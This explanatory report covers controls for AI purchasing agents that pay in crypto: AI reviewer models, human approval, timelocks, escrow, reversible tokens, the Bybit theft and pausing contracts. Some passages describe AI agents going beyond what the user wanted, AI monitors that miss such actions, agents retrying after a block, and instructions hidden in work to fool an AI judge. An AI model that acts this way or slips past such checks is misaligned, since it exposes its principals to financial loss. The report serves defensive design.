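Another AI system could approve the payments, since software doesn't get tired. Claude Code's auto mode already works this way for programming. A reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower check then clears most of the false alarms.

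In Anthropic's tests, the two checks together blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, but they let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic calls the system "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review where the stakes are high.

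With a 17% miss rate, retries raise the chance that a bad action gets through. Auto mode prompts a blocked agent to find a safer approach and stops it after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. If an agent made three bad attempts and the reviewer judged each independently, there would be a 43% chance that at least one got through. The chance is probably lower in practice because the attempts would resemble each other, but a payment agent should still have to wait for a person after a single refused transfer.

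Cursor's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer that blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. About 7% of chats have at least one interruption. These figures measure convenience, not how many harmful actions get through.

A second AI system is safer as an extra check that can block a payment than as one of the required signers. Its mistakes as a check only cause delays, but they can lose money if its signature replaces a person's. It might also make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both use the same model or read the same false invoice.

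The company could also use only the quick check and send everything it flags to an employee. In Anthropic's tests, that check missed 6.6% of the bad actions and flagged 8.5% of the ordinary ones. If those rates carried over to payments, which nobody has shown, the employee would spend 17 minutes a day reviewing 34 false alarms.

### When nobody answers

If the agent asks for approval and nobody replies, the safest default is not to pay. Of eight large payments spread evenly over the day, about five would need approval outside an eight-hour shift, and some could wait up to 16 hours. Most data purchases can wait that long, but a company needs somebody on call if its agent must add collateral to a loan before the lending contract sells the existing collateral.

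If payments were approved automatically after a time limit, an attacker could avoid human review by making the request when nobody is likely to respond, such as on a Friday night. When Claude Code's auto mode has no way of asking a person, it ends the process. A purchasing agent can instead cancel only the unapproved payment and continue with the others.

Requests should also expire. In a multisignature wallet, a signature normally remains valid until the wallet executes the transaction or executes another in its place. A proposal that is one signature short could therefore go through weeks later, when the price has changed or the supplier no longer controls the address. An attacker can also send so many requests that a tired employee approves one to make them stop, so the company should limit the number of open requests.

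### What an approver has to see

An employee who sees only a long string of characters and a button can't give meaningful approval. For each transaction, the screen should show at least the following.

| Information | How to show it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Supplier's name, full address, ledger and date of the last payment | A changed address, or the right address on the wrong ledger |
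| Amount | Tokens and dollars, next to the usual amount for that supplier | A misplaced decimal point |
| Resulting balances | Every token in the wallet, before and after | An agent that is giving away everything it has |
| Permissions | Who may take tokens later and how many, and any change to keyholders or the wallet's program | An unlimited token approval, or a takeover of the wallet |

Lobstar Wilde's mistake would have been obvious from the resulting balance, which was zero.

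The details shown to the approver should come from the transaction itself and from the company's order system. The agent's reasons can appear separately, but a manipulated agent can write a convincing explanation for a bad payment. Removing agents' explanations improved the results of Anthropic's AI reviewer and may help human reviewers too.

The balances and permissions shown to the approver come from a simulation, which is more likely to go out of date when a human must approve the transaction, because approval can take hours instead of seconds. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes dishonest websites that change a contract between the preview and the execution, so that a transaction that seemed to bring in a little ether does something else. The signer should therefore repeat the simulation just before the last signature and ask for approval again if the result has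 changed.

### Bybit and the three valid signatures

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than 400,000 ETH and related tokens from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, a loss that Bybit (2025) put at over $1.5 billion. The exchange was making a routine transfer from a cold wallet, whose keys it kept offline, to a hot wallet for daily use. According to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), three of the six keyholders gave valid signatures, and the money was gone within 13 blocks, or less than three minutes.

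The keyholders reviewed the transfer on Safe's website. Attackers had used a Safe developer's computer to alter the site so that it displayed the routine transfer but sent a different transaction to the keyholders' devices for signing. That transaction replaced the wallet's program with one the attackers controlled, which let them take everything. Because the transaction itself moved no money, a rule requiring approval only above a certain amount would not have applied to it.

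Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last of the three signers. Cyfrin's *Case Study Bybit Hack* says he checked the web address and the destination on his screen, and both looked right. He admitted that he "didn't check fully" on his hardware wallet, the small device that holds the key and shows what it is about to sign. The emergency call came half an hour after he signed, when the transfers were probably already final.

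Rivas and colleagues reconstructed the signing requests from the Bybit theft and found that careful reading might not have been enough to detect the false one, although *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM reports criticism that the signers signed blindly. The real and false versions differed slightly, and the important part was raw data that neither a browser wallet nor a hardware wallet could translate into plain language. The false request also used an unusual type of operation, but Bybit had used the same type for a legitimate transfer in January.

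Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out that all the signers also relied on the same website. DL News reported that the security firm Sygnia found no break-in at Bybit itself and traced the malicious code to Safe's systems. Requiring all six signatures would therefore have helped only if somebody had noticed the difference on a device. The ledger correctly recorded that three authorised people had signed, but it could not show what they believed they were signing.

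Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) lists two earlier thefts in which users saw something different from what they signed: $230 million from the exchange WazirX and $50 million from the lending service Radiant Capital, both in 2024.

The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* recommends simulating transactions before signing, delaying large withdrawals and checking the raw data separately. Simulation alone may not be enough. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, neither manual checks of the screen nor simulations exposed the Radiant theft, because the false data went only to the signing devices. A simulation has to use the exact data that the device will sign, and it has to run on a computer that doesn't depend on the wallet's website.

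Safe now rejects a proposal if its signature doesn't match the displayed transaction. Rivas and colleagues recommend going further with a simpler wallet that allows only ordinary transfers, so that a hardware wallet can show the whole request in readable form. They also suggest an internal service that checks transactions against the company's rules.

Both ideas suit the purchasing company, whose agent only needs to make stablecoin payments. The wallet that holds the $200,000 can have a fixed program that makes only those payments. An approver's device then needs to display only the recipient, token and amount, which the approver can compare with the order on a separate computer.

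## Building in a delay or a period for reversal

Bybit's emergency call came half an hour after the last signature, when the money had already gone. A company can give itself time to respond to such a discovery by making a transaction wait before it executes, so that somebody can cancel it while the money is still in the wallet. It can also pay with a token that the sender can reclaim for a few days after the recipient receives it.

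### Timelocks

A timelock makes an announced transaction wait for a fixed period before it can execute. In a smart-contract account, the agent first announces a payment, and the account's program records its exact contents and the earliest time it can execute. During the wait, anyone can see the announcement, and a named party can cancel the payment. If it isn't cancelled, the program can carry it out exactly as announced once the wait ends.

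A custodian can get a similar effect by waiting 12 hours before it signs. This wait is private and adds no network fee, whereas an announcement on the ledger shows traders and competitors what the company is about to do. But an attacker who takes over the custodian's computers can skip the custodian's wait, while the ledger's nodes enforce a wait written into the account program.

Like an approver, the person who can cancel needs a key that the agent can't use. The wait also has to apply to changes to the wallet's program and to the wait itself, because otherwise an attacker could start by setting the wait to zero. At Bybit, the keyholders signed a transaction without knowing that it would replace the wallet's program. If such changes had required a day's wait, the routine transfer they expected would not have arrived, and somebody would probably have asked why.

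### Vaults with a recovery key

Bitcoin's timelocks are more basic. Every transaction has a field that sets the earliest time it can enter a block, and a coin's owner can also make the coin unspendable until a certain date or for a certain number of blocks. These rules only postpone spending, so they don't by themselves let the owner cancel a theft. *Bitcoin Covenants* (Möser, Eyal and Sirer, 2016) proposed a vault that would let the owner cancel one. It has two keys, a vault key for normal withdrawals and a recovery key that the owner keeps offline.

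1. The owner sends coins to the vault. The vault key can only start a withdrawal, and cannot complete one.
2. The withdrawal appears publicly on the ledger, and the coins stay locked for 100 blocks, or about 17 hours.
3. If nobody objects, the recipient can spend the coins after the lock expires.
4. If the owner sees a withdrawal that they did not make, they use the recovery key to redirect the coins at once. The redirected coins go into a new lock of 100 blocks.

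A thief who has only the vault key gets nothing if the owner reacts in time. If the thief has both keys, the thief and the owner can keep redirecting the coins forever, and neither can take the money out. The thief might offer to release the coins for a share, but contacting the owner to do so gives investigators a lead. A long lock makes it cheap for the owner to keep blocking the thief, because this takes only one transaction every 17 hours.

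A stalemate over $200,000 would be almost as bad for the purchasing company as a theft, but the prospect of one gives thieves less reason to steal the keys. The design also depends on someone watching the ledger. MIT Digital Currency Initiative's *A Comparison of Bitcoin Covenant Proposals for Vaults* calls the main benefit "reactive security" and mentions watchtowers, services that watch for withdrawals on the owner's behalf.

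### How long the delay has to be

A delay of length D is useful only if

D > time to notice + time to decide + time to cancel

The company has to use its slowest plausible response times when setting the delay, because an attacker can choose when to act. Cancelling can take longer than expected if the recovery key is in a safe across town.

Suppose the purchasing company's agent adds a supplier or changes a supplier's address. An employee approves the change, and the account program then blocks normal payments to that address for 12 hours. The 400 daily payments to existing suppliers go out as before. The delay gives a second employee time to phone the supplier and cancel the change if the address is wrong. This takes about an hour. The office is open from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays.

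| Hold begins | Hold ends | Office hours in between |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 11:00 | Tuesday 23:00 | 6 hours |
| Wednesday 2:00 | Wednesday 14:00 | 5 hours |
| Tuesday 17:30 | Wednesday 5:30 | None |
| Friday 17:30 | Saturday 5:30 | None |

Holds that begin between 16:00 and 22:00 from Monday to Thursday, or between 16:00 on Friday and 22:00 on Sunday, leave less than one office hour for the check. These periods make up 78 of the week's 168 hours, and a thief who has stolen the first employee's key would wait for Friday evening.

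The hold would have to last 66 hours to guarantee an office hour, and a supplier approved on Monday morning could then not receive normal payments until Thursday. An automatic alert to an employee on call would cause less delay. Even if that person sleeps through the alert for eight hours, a 12-hour hold leaves enough time to cancel. The supplier won't answer the phone at night, so the employee should cancel any change that they can't explain. If the change was genuine, the agent can submit it again the next day.

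When everyone is absent, a payment that needs approval stays in the wallet, but a held payment goes out when the hold ends. The company therefore needs both an approval and a hold for large payments.

A theft is also harder to notice during a hold. Many companies discover a theft because money is missing, but during a hold nothing is missing yet, so somebody has to read the announcement of the transaction and recognise that it is wrong.

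### Escrow

Nakamoto suggested escrow to protect buyers. Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) is a smart contract that provides escrow for stablecoins and other tokens. The buyer pays into the contract and names the seller, the amount and an address for refunds. The seller can refund the buyer at any time while the contract holds the money. If they disagree, an arbiter can order a refund. If there has been no refund by the time the lockup ends, the seller can withdraw the money without the arbiter.

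The arbiter can send the money only to the seller or to the refund address, and can't extend the lockup. This is much safer than giving the money to an intermediary. But Circle points out that a dishonest arbiter can buy something under another name, keep it and approve a refund to himself. A manipulated agent could also give the attacker's address as the refund address, so the company's account program should accept only refund addresses that belong to the company.

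If the purchasing agent paid for everything through escrow with a four-day lockup, $80,000 of its suppliers' money would be waiting at any time. At 5% annual interest, that would cost the suppliers $4,000 a year together, or less than three cents per purchase. Cash flow matters more than the interest for a small seller who has to pay for electricity now. Circle's contract allows early withdrawal for a fee if the arbiter and the seller agree. Circle suggests that an arbiter might hold back only 5% of receipts, which would reduce the amount waiting from $80,000 to $4,000. If a seller has already withdrawn the money for a disputed purchase, the arbiter can pay the refund and record a debt to be repaid from the seller's later sales.

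Escrow also needs at least two transactions per purchase, and the cost of withdrawing rises with the number of payments even when the seller collects them all at once. Arbitrating a $50 dispute would cost at least $50. The company would do better to reserve escrow for purchases such as a $3,000 dataset from a seller it has never used.

### Reversible tokens

*ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (Wang, Wang and Boneh, 2022) proposes tokens whose transfers can be reversed during a limited dispute window, for example four days. ERC-20R is for ordinary tokens such as stablecoins, and ERC-721R is for tokens that are each unique, such as digital artworks.

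Each ERC-20R account has two balances. Incoming tokens go into the unsettled balance, where a dispute can still reach them. When the dispute window has passed, they move to the settled balance and nobody can claw them back. A dispute then takes these steps:

1. **Request.** The victim identifies the transaction, links to evidence and deposits a stake, a sum that they may lose. Only an address that the transaction directly affected can make a request.
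2. **Freeze.** A panel of judges, perhaps 12 chosen at random from a large pool, looks at the evidence and decides within a day or two. If they reject the request, the victim loses the stake. If they accept it, the token's contract traces the tokens and freezes them.
3. **Trial.** Both sides present evidence to the same judges. This can take weeks or months, during which the tokens stay frozen.
4. **Reversal or release.** The judges either return the tokens to the victim or lift the freeze. A victim who loses may have to compensate the other side out of the stake.

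The contract checks the date of the disputed transfer, so even corrupt judges can't reverse one from last year. But it does this when the judges order the freeze, so the victim has to notice the theft and the judges have to decide within the 96-hour window. Suppose a thief robs the purchasing company at 18:00 on Friday and an employee notices at 9:00 on Monday. By then 63 hours have passed, and the judges have 33 left, which is enough if they take one day to decide but not if they take two.

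### Following the stolen tokens

By the time of the freeze, the thief has usually moved the tokens. Suppose a thief takes 1,000 tokens, sends 250 to each of two other accounts and keeps 500. The contract starts at the thief's first account and freezes whatever is there, up to the amount stolen:

frozen at an account = the smaller of (amount still to find there, unsettled balance there)

The contract freezes 500 tokens in the account, leaving 500 to trace. It then goes through the payments out of that account, newest first, and makes each recipient responsible for up to the amount received. It freezes 250 in each of the two recipients' accounts, bringing the total to 1,000. If one recipient had already spent 100 at a shop, the contract would freeze 150 in that recipient's account and 100 in the shop's, even if the shop knew nothing about the theft.

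The newest-first rule is partly arbitrary. If an account holds 10 stolen tokens and 10 honest ones, pays 10 to Bob and later pays 10 to Carol, the contract freezes Carol's tokens and not Bob's. Wang and colleagues argue that no answer is correct, since nothing distinguishes the stolen tokens from the others. They show that splitting the burden evenly can sometimes freeze less than the victim lost. The newest-first rule always freezes the full amount if no one has destroyed any of the tokens in the meantime (for example, by redeeming a stablecoin for dollars) and there are no earlier freezes.

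The whole trace runs in one transaction, so nobody can move tokens while it is under way. The computation grows with the number of transfers, and Ethereum limits how much fits into a block. A thief who made enough tiny transfers might therefore make the trace too large to run.

ERC-721R is simpler because a unique token can be in only one place. The contract freezes it there and returns it if the victim wins. An honest buyer who got it from the thief loses it, which matches the law on stolen property in many countries.

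### Selling immediate settlement

A reversible token is hard to exchange for an irreversible one. If a thief trades stolen reversible tokens for ether and the buyer hands over the ether immediately, the judges may later take the tokens back, leaving the buyer with neither. A careful buyer therefore accepts only settled tokens or waits until the dispute window has passed. This delay also stops the thief from escaping. In the theft from Drift Protocol in April 2026, about $230 million in USDC moved between ledgers over several hours, according to PYMNTS's *Circle CEO Defends Company’s Response to Stablecoin Hacks* (2026). A four-day wait before the money could leave would have held it for much longer than the thieves needed to move it.

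Two reversible tokens can be traded without a delay, because if one side of the trade is reversed, the other side can request a reversal too. Wang and colleagues conclude that "reversibility is viral", since other tokens would have to become reversible to avoid the delay. That seems optimistic, because people could just as easily avoid the delay by refusing reversible tokens, and a follow-up paper predicts that many exchanges and lending services will do so.

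That follow-up, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens*, treats ERC-20R as a wrapper. The owner locks up ordinary tokens and receives the same number of reversible ones, which anyone can exchange back once they have settled. The paper then proposes R-Pool, a market where a recipient who can't wait sells unsettled tokens for slightly fewer ordinary ones. Investors supply the ordinary tokens and bear the loss if a dispute takes the unsettled ones back. The rate is

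r = R · min(1, s / (v · κ))

R is the median price that several risk-rating firms offer for these tokens. The pool holds v tokens, of which s are settled, and κ is the share of settled tokens below which the rate starts to fall. If R is 0.99 and κ is 0.5, a seller who has just received 50 tokens from the purchasing agent gets 49.5 tokens for them when at least half the pool is settled, and 29.7 when only 30% is.

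The rating firms have to invest in the pool, so they lose money if they rate stolen tokens as safe. A thief could still ask for a rating just before a theft and use it just after. To prevent this, each account has a counter that goes up with every transfer in or out, and a rating expires when the count changes. A seller who receives a payment every few seconds might struggle to use a rating before it expires.

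A thief could also bet against the pool by borrowing and selling its shares, selling it stolen tokens, and buying the shares back after the pool's loss. Wang and colleagues calculate that if the thief can borrow at most 10% of the shares, capping the rate at 0.91 ensures that the thief never gains more than by stealing ordinary tokens. But at that rate an honest seller gives up at least $4.50 on a $50 sale, which is more than the $2.50 profit assumed earlier, so the pool would be useless for most of the purchasing agent's suppliers.

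They compare this market with one for withdrawals from certain layer 2 ledgers, where users can either wait seven days or sell their claims early. A buyer there can independently check that the withdrawal is valid, but checking the ledger can't show that a payment will never be disputed.

A thief with an unrestricted key to the agent's wallet can also get around the wrapper. The company's own tokens are settled, so the thief can exchange them for ordinary tokens before sending them away, and no judge can get them back. An account can permanently switch off this exchange, an option meant mainly for smart contracts. To close this gap, the company would have to use that option or have the signer block the exchange.

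### What delay and reversal cost

A delay can cost a trader more than the errors it prevents. Ether lost almost 7% of its value in three days around the start of December 2026, and a trader whose sale was delayed for four days could have lost that much without any theft. The purchasing agent faces less risk because it pays in dollars for things priced in dollars, and the worst result of a delay is usually an expired offer.

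Reversal shifts part of the loss to people who did nothing wrong. The shop in the example has already handed over its goods and may lose 100 tokens. It can protect itself by accepting only settled tokens or by waiting, but then it gives up the quick settlement that attracts payees to ledgers.

Much also depends on the judges. Wang and colleagues would pay them the same however they vote, and keep their names secret until the vote is over so that nobody knows whom to bribe. They admit that bribery would still be possible. An attacker could also try to fill the pool with people he controls. If he controlled 30% of the pool, he would have a majority on a random panel of 12 in about 4% of cases, and he could file many claims to improve his chances. Checking judges' identities would make this harder, but the system would then depend on the organisation that checks them.

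Earlier designs gave the payer too much power. A 2018 draft by Dean Eigenmann let the sender recall a payment for 30 days without giving a reason, so a customer could use a service for 28 days and then take the money back. Requiring evidence and a stake discourages this, but the problem remains for the data that the purchasing agent buys, since judges will often have only the agent's word against the seller's. Paying 12 judges even $5 each would cost more than a typical purchase, so a reversible token would mainly protect the company against large losses.

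### What is in use

| Mechanism | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Timelocks on Bitcoin and in smart-contract accounts | In use |
| Bitcoin vaults with transactions signed in advance | Possible under today's rules |
| Bitcoin vaults that use covenants | Proposals, with a working design on another ledger |
| Circle's Refund Protocol | Published code and a sample application |
| ERC-20R | Prototype code |
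| R-Pool | Research design |
| Arbitration for AI agents on Arc | Plan |

Möser and colleagues' vault needs a covenant, a rule that limits where coins can go next, but Bitcoin doesn't have the instruction they proposed. *Bitcoin Vault Covenants* lists four competing designs for adding something similar and one that already works on Elements, a separate ledger related to Bitcoin. Bitcoin Optech describes vaults that need no new rules, because their owners sign the permitted transactions in advance and then destroy the key so nobody can sign others. On Ethereum, a smart-contract account can enforce a vault's rules today, as long as its program has no errors.

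At least one company, Lossless, has run a system for reversing token transfers. It offered wrapped tokens and let anyone who had deposited a stake freeze an address after a hack. Only one address could be frozen per hack, so a thief who quickly split up the money could keep most of it. The company alone decided whether to return the frozen money.

Circle has mostly discussed refunds rather than introduced them. It describes its Refund Protocol as a "model smart contract solution", meaning code for others to build on. Protos' *Circle rarely freezes stolen funds but wants reversible transactions* reported on comments that Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, made to the Financial Times in September 2025. He said the company was considering reversibility and saw "an inherent tension" between immediate and irrevocable transfers. Protos objected that near-instant finality is much of the point of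 a stablecoin. According to Unlock Blockchain, the idea was to add counter-payments on Circle's ledger, Arc, without changing the original entries, and only if all parties agreed. A thief won't agree to a refund after the theft, so the parties would have to accept the terms before any money moved.

The Block's *Circle launches Arc mainnet with BlackRock and Visa among validators* (2026) reported that Arc opened to the public on 16 September 2026 with finality in under a second. Circle promised in its launch statement that "final means final" and did not include refunds among the six design choices it listed. A month later, chief executive Jeremy Allaire described a project in which AI jurors and human arbitrators would decide whether an agent's disputed work deserved payment, but he did not present it as available, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent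 Payment Disputes* (2026). PYMNTS's *Getting Money Back Could Be Stablecoins’ Next Big Selling Point* (2026) likewise described recovering payments as an opportunity for banks and payment firms.

Arc's documentation includes a sample application that combines escrow with an AI judge. A client deposits USDC, a freelancer uploads the work, and an OpenAI model compares it with the agreed criteria. The contract then pays the freelancer or refunds the client. The model's mistakes can cost no more than the deposit, which makes this safer than having an AI system approve transfers from a whole wallet. But a freelancer could hide instructions to the model in the uploaded work, and there should be a way to appeal to a person.

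The purchasing company can set up its 12-hour hold without anyone else's consent. It can use escrow only if the seller will wait for the money, or a reversible token only if the seller will accept it.

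## Stopping an agent or a contract that is already running

A 12-hour hold gives the company time to cancel one payment, but a faulty agent keeps proposing others until somebody stops it. Stopping it could mean ending the program that runs the model, taking away the agent's authority to sign, suspending a smart contract or halting an entire ledger. Different people can take each of these steps, and each step leaves something else running.

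| What stops | Who can stop it | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model process | Whoever runs the software or the computer | Seconds | Other copies of the agent, signed payments, token approvals, loans, deployed contracts |
| The agent's signing authority | The custodian, or the owner of a smart-contract account | Seconds at a custodian, usually under a minute on Ethereum | Token approvals, loans, deployed contracts |
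| A smart contract | Whoever holds its pause key, if it has one | Often 30 to 90 minutes after an alert | Copies of the contract, and any money that has already left |
| A whole ledger | Enough of its validators acting together | As long as they take to agree | Assets that have already moved to other ledgers |

### The agent and its authority

The obvious first step is to end the agent's program, but a second copy of the agent, or a thief who has copied its key, could still make transactions. Ending the program can also lose money if the agent has borrowed against collateral, because the agent can no longer add collateral when the price falls, and the lending contract may sell the collateral it already holds.

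It is usually better to revoke the agent's signing authority first, because that blocks every copy of the agent at once. If a custodian holds the funds, the company disables the agent's login. With a smart-contract account, the owner sends a transaction that removes the agent's key. An unrestricted private key can't be revoked, so a company that gave its agent one has to move the money instead.

If the purchasing agent starts sending a $50 payment every second and an employee takes 30 minutes to revoke its key, the company loses $90,000. With the refilling allowance described earlier, the company loses about $5,400.

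It is easy to overlook payments that the agent has signed but nobody has submitted. Under x402, a signed message from an ordinary account works until it expires or the owner cancels it. A smart-contract account, however, checks the key again when the facilitator submits the message, and refuses the payment if the owner has removed the key. Signed messages can also get around a freeze on an address. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes a theft in November 2025. The company behind the ledger Sonic froze a suspected thief's address within two hours, but the thief used signed permissions to move the tokens from another address, and 78.5% of the money was lost.

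Halting a whole ledger is a last resort because it stops everyone's transactions. Validators halted BNB Chain in October 2022 during a theft from its bridge, and Flow in December 2025 after someone created counterfeit tokens and extracted about $3.9 million. Validators are unlikely to do this for a company that has lost $200,000, and Bitcoin and Ethereum have too many independent validators to halt on request.

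### Bankr suspends its service

A company that runs many agents can stop them all by suspending its own service. Bankr, whose payment bot had sent away Grok's tokens earlier in May 2026, did this on 19 May. According to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), Bankr halted all swaps, transfers and token deployments after an attacker got into 14 customers' wallets, and promised to repay the losses. MGR Online's *แฮกเกอร์เจาะ 14 กระเป๋าเงิน Bankr* reported at least 14 wallets. Some customers reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet.

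How much the suspension helped depends on how the attacker got in. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot to get unauthorised transactions signed. If so, the thief needed Bankr's system, and the suspension blocked further thefts. But Austen Allred, one of the victims, found no sign that anyone else had logged into his account and concluded that the thief had got the keys some other way. A thief with the keys can sign with any wallet software, so suspending Bankr would block its customers but not the thief.

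Bankr seems to have taken the possibility of stolen keys seriously. It told affected customers to abandon their wallets, create new ones on a clean device and move whatever was left. It warned one customer that the attacker probably had their seed phrase, the list of words from which a wallet derives its keys.

### How a pause works

A smart contract runs only when somebody calls it, so stopping one means making those calls fail. A contract with a pause function stores a setting that its sensitive functions check first. Whoever holds the pause key sends a transaction that changes the setting, and calls to those functions then fail until somebody changes it back.

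*The Feasibility of a Smart Contract "Kill Switch"* (Seneviratne, 2024) compared several ledgers and found that on Ethereum a contract can be stopped only in ways that its developers wrote into it. They can include a pause function or make the contract upgradeable. They could once also include a self-destruct function that removed the contract's code. Since an Ethereum upgrade in March 2024, that function still sends out the contract's ether but deletes the code only if the contract was created in the same transaction. On a private ledger such as Hyperledger Fabric, run by a known group of organisations, administrators have more direct control.

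Many contracts have no pause function. *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (2022) studied 181 incidents involving DeFi, meaning financial services that run on smart contracts, on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain between 2018 and 2022. Only 87 of the 183 victims had a pause function.

### How quickly people use it

Having a pause function does not ensure that it is used in time. Of those 87 victims, 51 paused within 48 hours. Only one did so within the first hour, 24 took between one and six hours, and the other 26 took longer. In the study's statistical model, faster pauses and public disclosure were associated with less harm, but having had an audit and a pause function in place showed no clear effect. The sample is small, and the incidents are old by the standards of this field.

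Elem and Talmon's more recent figures look much better. They collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that somebody could in principle have intervened on the ledger in 601 of them. Somebody did intervene in 130, and they could verify the timing of 52 of these interventions. The median time to contain the incident was about 30 minutes where a fixed set of keyholders could act alone. Councils with delegated emergency powers took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks.

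However, they measure from the first credible alert or detection, whereas the older study measures from the incident. The difference can be large. Thieves took $625 million from the Ronin bridge in March 2022, and nobody detected it for six days. Elem and Talmon also selected well-documented cases in which somebody had intervened, so 30 minutes is probably optimistic for an ordinary project.

Much of the money has usually gone by the time anyone intervenes. Elem and Talmon give each intervention a containment score, which appears to be the share of the money saved. They score the theft from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui ledger, at 73%, which roughly matches the $162 million of $220 million that validators froze. The median score was 25.8% for interventions that affected only certain accounts or functions and 10.0% for those that stopped a whole application or ledger. The averages were higher,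 at 43.5% and 40.4%, because some interventions saved nearly everything.

The paper concludes that faster interventions save more. Its averages do not fit this neatly, since keyholders saved 38.0% and the slower councils saved 54.4%, but with only nine council cases, the comparison is weak evidence either way.

Two thefts show how long it can take to pause a running contract. The attack on the lending service Radiant Capital began at 15:46 UTC one day in October 2024, and the service's council had paused it on all the affected ledgers by 17:40, nearly two hours later. At Cork Protocol in May 2025, the team responded to an alert by calling in outside security specialists and paused the remaining markets within about an hour. This protected those markets, but the attacker had already emptied the one he targeted.

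### Thefts that take one transaction

A faster human response would not have helped in most cases. *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy, 2025) examined 298 attacks from 2020 to April 2025 and found that 71.2% of the exploits ran in a single transaction. A transaction either executes completely or has no effect except its fee, so a person cannot pause it partway through.

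In the incidents from 2018 to 2022, 56% of attackers published their attack contract some time before first using it. Software could in theory analyse such a contract and alert the victim before the attack. But an attacker can also publish the contract and use it in the same block, as Alhaidari and colleagues point out, and has a strong reason to do so once defenders start looking for these contracts.

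Other software looks for attacks among pending transactions. *Protecting DeFi Platforms against Non-Price Flash Loan Attacks* (2025) presents FlashGuard, which recognises an attack in the public transaction pool in 150 milliseconds on average. It then sends its own transaction, which slightly changes the victim's contract so that the attack fails. This works only if the attack passes through the public pool and FlashGuard's transaction executes first. At least 18 of the older incidents went through Flashbots, a service that passes transactions privately to block producers.

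*DeFiFusion* (2026) makes the more doubtful claim that detecting an attack within seconds leaves enough time to pause a contract, because confirmation and finality take seconds to minutes. A pause in a later block does not reverse an earlier theft. Fast detection can still prevent a second theft, which is valuable when several pools share the same flaw.

A check can stop a single-transaction theft only if it runs before or during that transaction. Alhaidari and colleagues propose putting a small machine-learning classifier inside the contract. In tests on attacks that were not in its training data, one version caught over 97%. Its overall accuracy was 90%, and its F1 score, which combines missed attacks with false alarms, was 82%. The false-alarm rate implied by these figures is about one in eight legitimate transactions. At that rate, the classifier would reject around 50 of the purchasing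 agent's 400 daily payments.

Fixed rules are easier to accept. On the layer 2 ledger Linea, the Credible Layer lets each application list conditions that must never occur, such as a healthy loan becoming unsafe in one transaction. The operator that orders Linea's transactions simulates each one and drops any that would break a rule. Elem and Talmon say this design produces no false positives, but that is true only if the rules are correct.

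### Circuit breakers and outflow limits

An automatic circuit breaker suspends a contract when a quantity such as a price or the amount leaving the contract crosses a threshold. If the contract rejects a suspicious withdrawal by making the transaction fail, it can't also pause itself in the same transaction, because Ethereum discards every change made by a failed transaction, including a change to the pause setting. The contract has to block the withdrawal without causing an error, or rely on outside software to detect the failure and send a separate transaction to pause it.

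An outflow limit avoids the problem because it only has to block withdrawals. *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (2024) describes capping each withdrawal at a number of tokens or a share of the contract's balance. The contract also needs a limit on total withdrawals per period, as the agent's wallet does.

Take a pool that holds $10 million and allows 5% of that, or $500,000, to leave in any hour. A thief finds a flaw, and the team pauses the pool after 20 minutes. Without the limit, the thief can take all $10 million, possibly in a single transaction. With it, he can take at most $500,000, and it makes no difference whether he uses one transaction or a thousand. (Like the agent's daily cap, the limit has to be a rolling one.)

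Somebody still has to respond. If nobody does for eight hours, the thief can take eight hourly allowances, or $4 million.

This protection also delays honest users. If depositors with $2 million want to leave during a market panic, the last of them will wait three hours. An attacker can also block other withdrawals deliberately by depositing $500,000 and withdrawing it again every hour to use up the allowance, which costs little more than network fees. *DeFi Security* (2023) suggests limiting withdrawals minus deposits, for a fund whose managers can move its money. In this pool, that rule would prevent the attack because the attacker's deposit would add as much to the allowance as the withdrawal used up. The rule would need reliable prices, though, because a thief could take out more by depositing a worthless token that the contract accepted at an inflated value.

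### What a pause costs

Pausing a contract to stop a thief also blocks everyone else who uses it. Suppose a borrower owes $70,000 against collateral worth $100,000, and the contract sells the collateral if the loan exceeds 80% of the collateral's value. During a pause, the collateral falls to $87,000, which puts the loan just over the limit. The borrower has the money to repay but can't, and when the contract reopens, automated traders may buy the collateral at a discount before the borrower can act.

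Seneviratne warns that the pause key also becomes a target. A thief who steals it can't necessarily take deposits, but he can demand a ransom or bet against the project's token just before pausing the contract. An insider can do the same. MakerDAO, the organisation behind the stablecoin DAI, has retired an emergency shutdown that token holders could trigger. Elem and Talmon list the risk of malicious use among the difficulties with such designs.

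They set out the trade-off as an expected cost:

expected cost = C + Σ Pr(h) · (T · D(h) + B), summing over the types of incident h

C is the ongoing cost of letting somebody hold the power, including lost trust. Pr(h) is the probability of an incident, T is the time to contain it, D(h) is the loss per minute, and B is the harm the pause does to users.

Suppose the $10 million pool, this time without an outflow limit, has a 2% chance each year of a theft that drains $50,000 a minute. The pool loses $1.5 million if a single keyholder takes 30 minutes to stop the contract, and $3.75 million if a council takes 75 minutes. The faster response therefore saves an average of $45,000 a year (2% of the $2.25 million difference), and the keyholder is the better choice only if the extra risk of misuse costs less than that. But if 71.2% of thefts take everything in one transaction, a faster response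 reduces losses only in the other 28.8%, and the average saving falls to about $13,000 a year.

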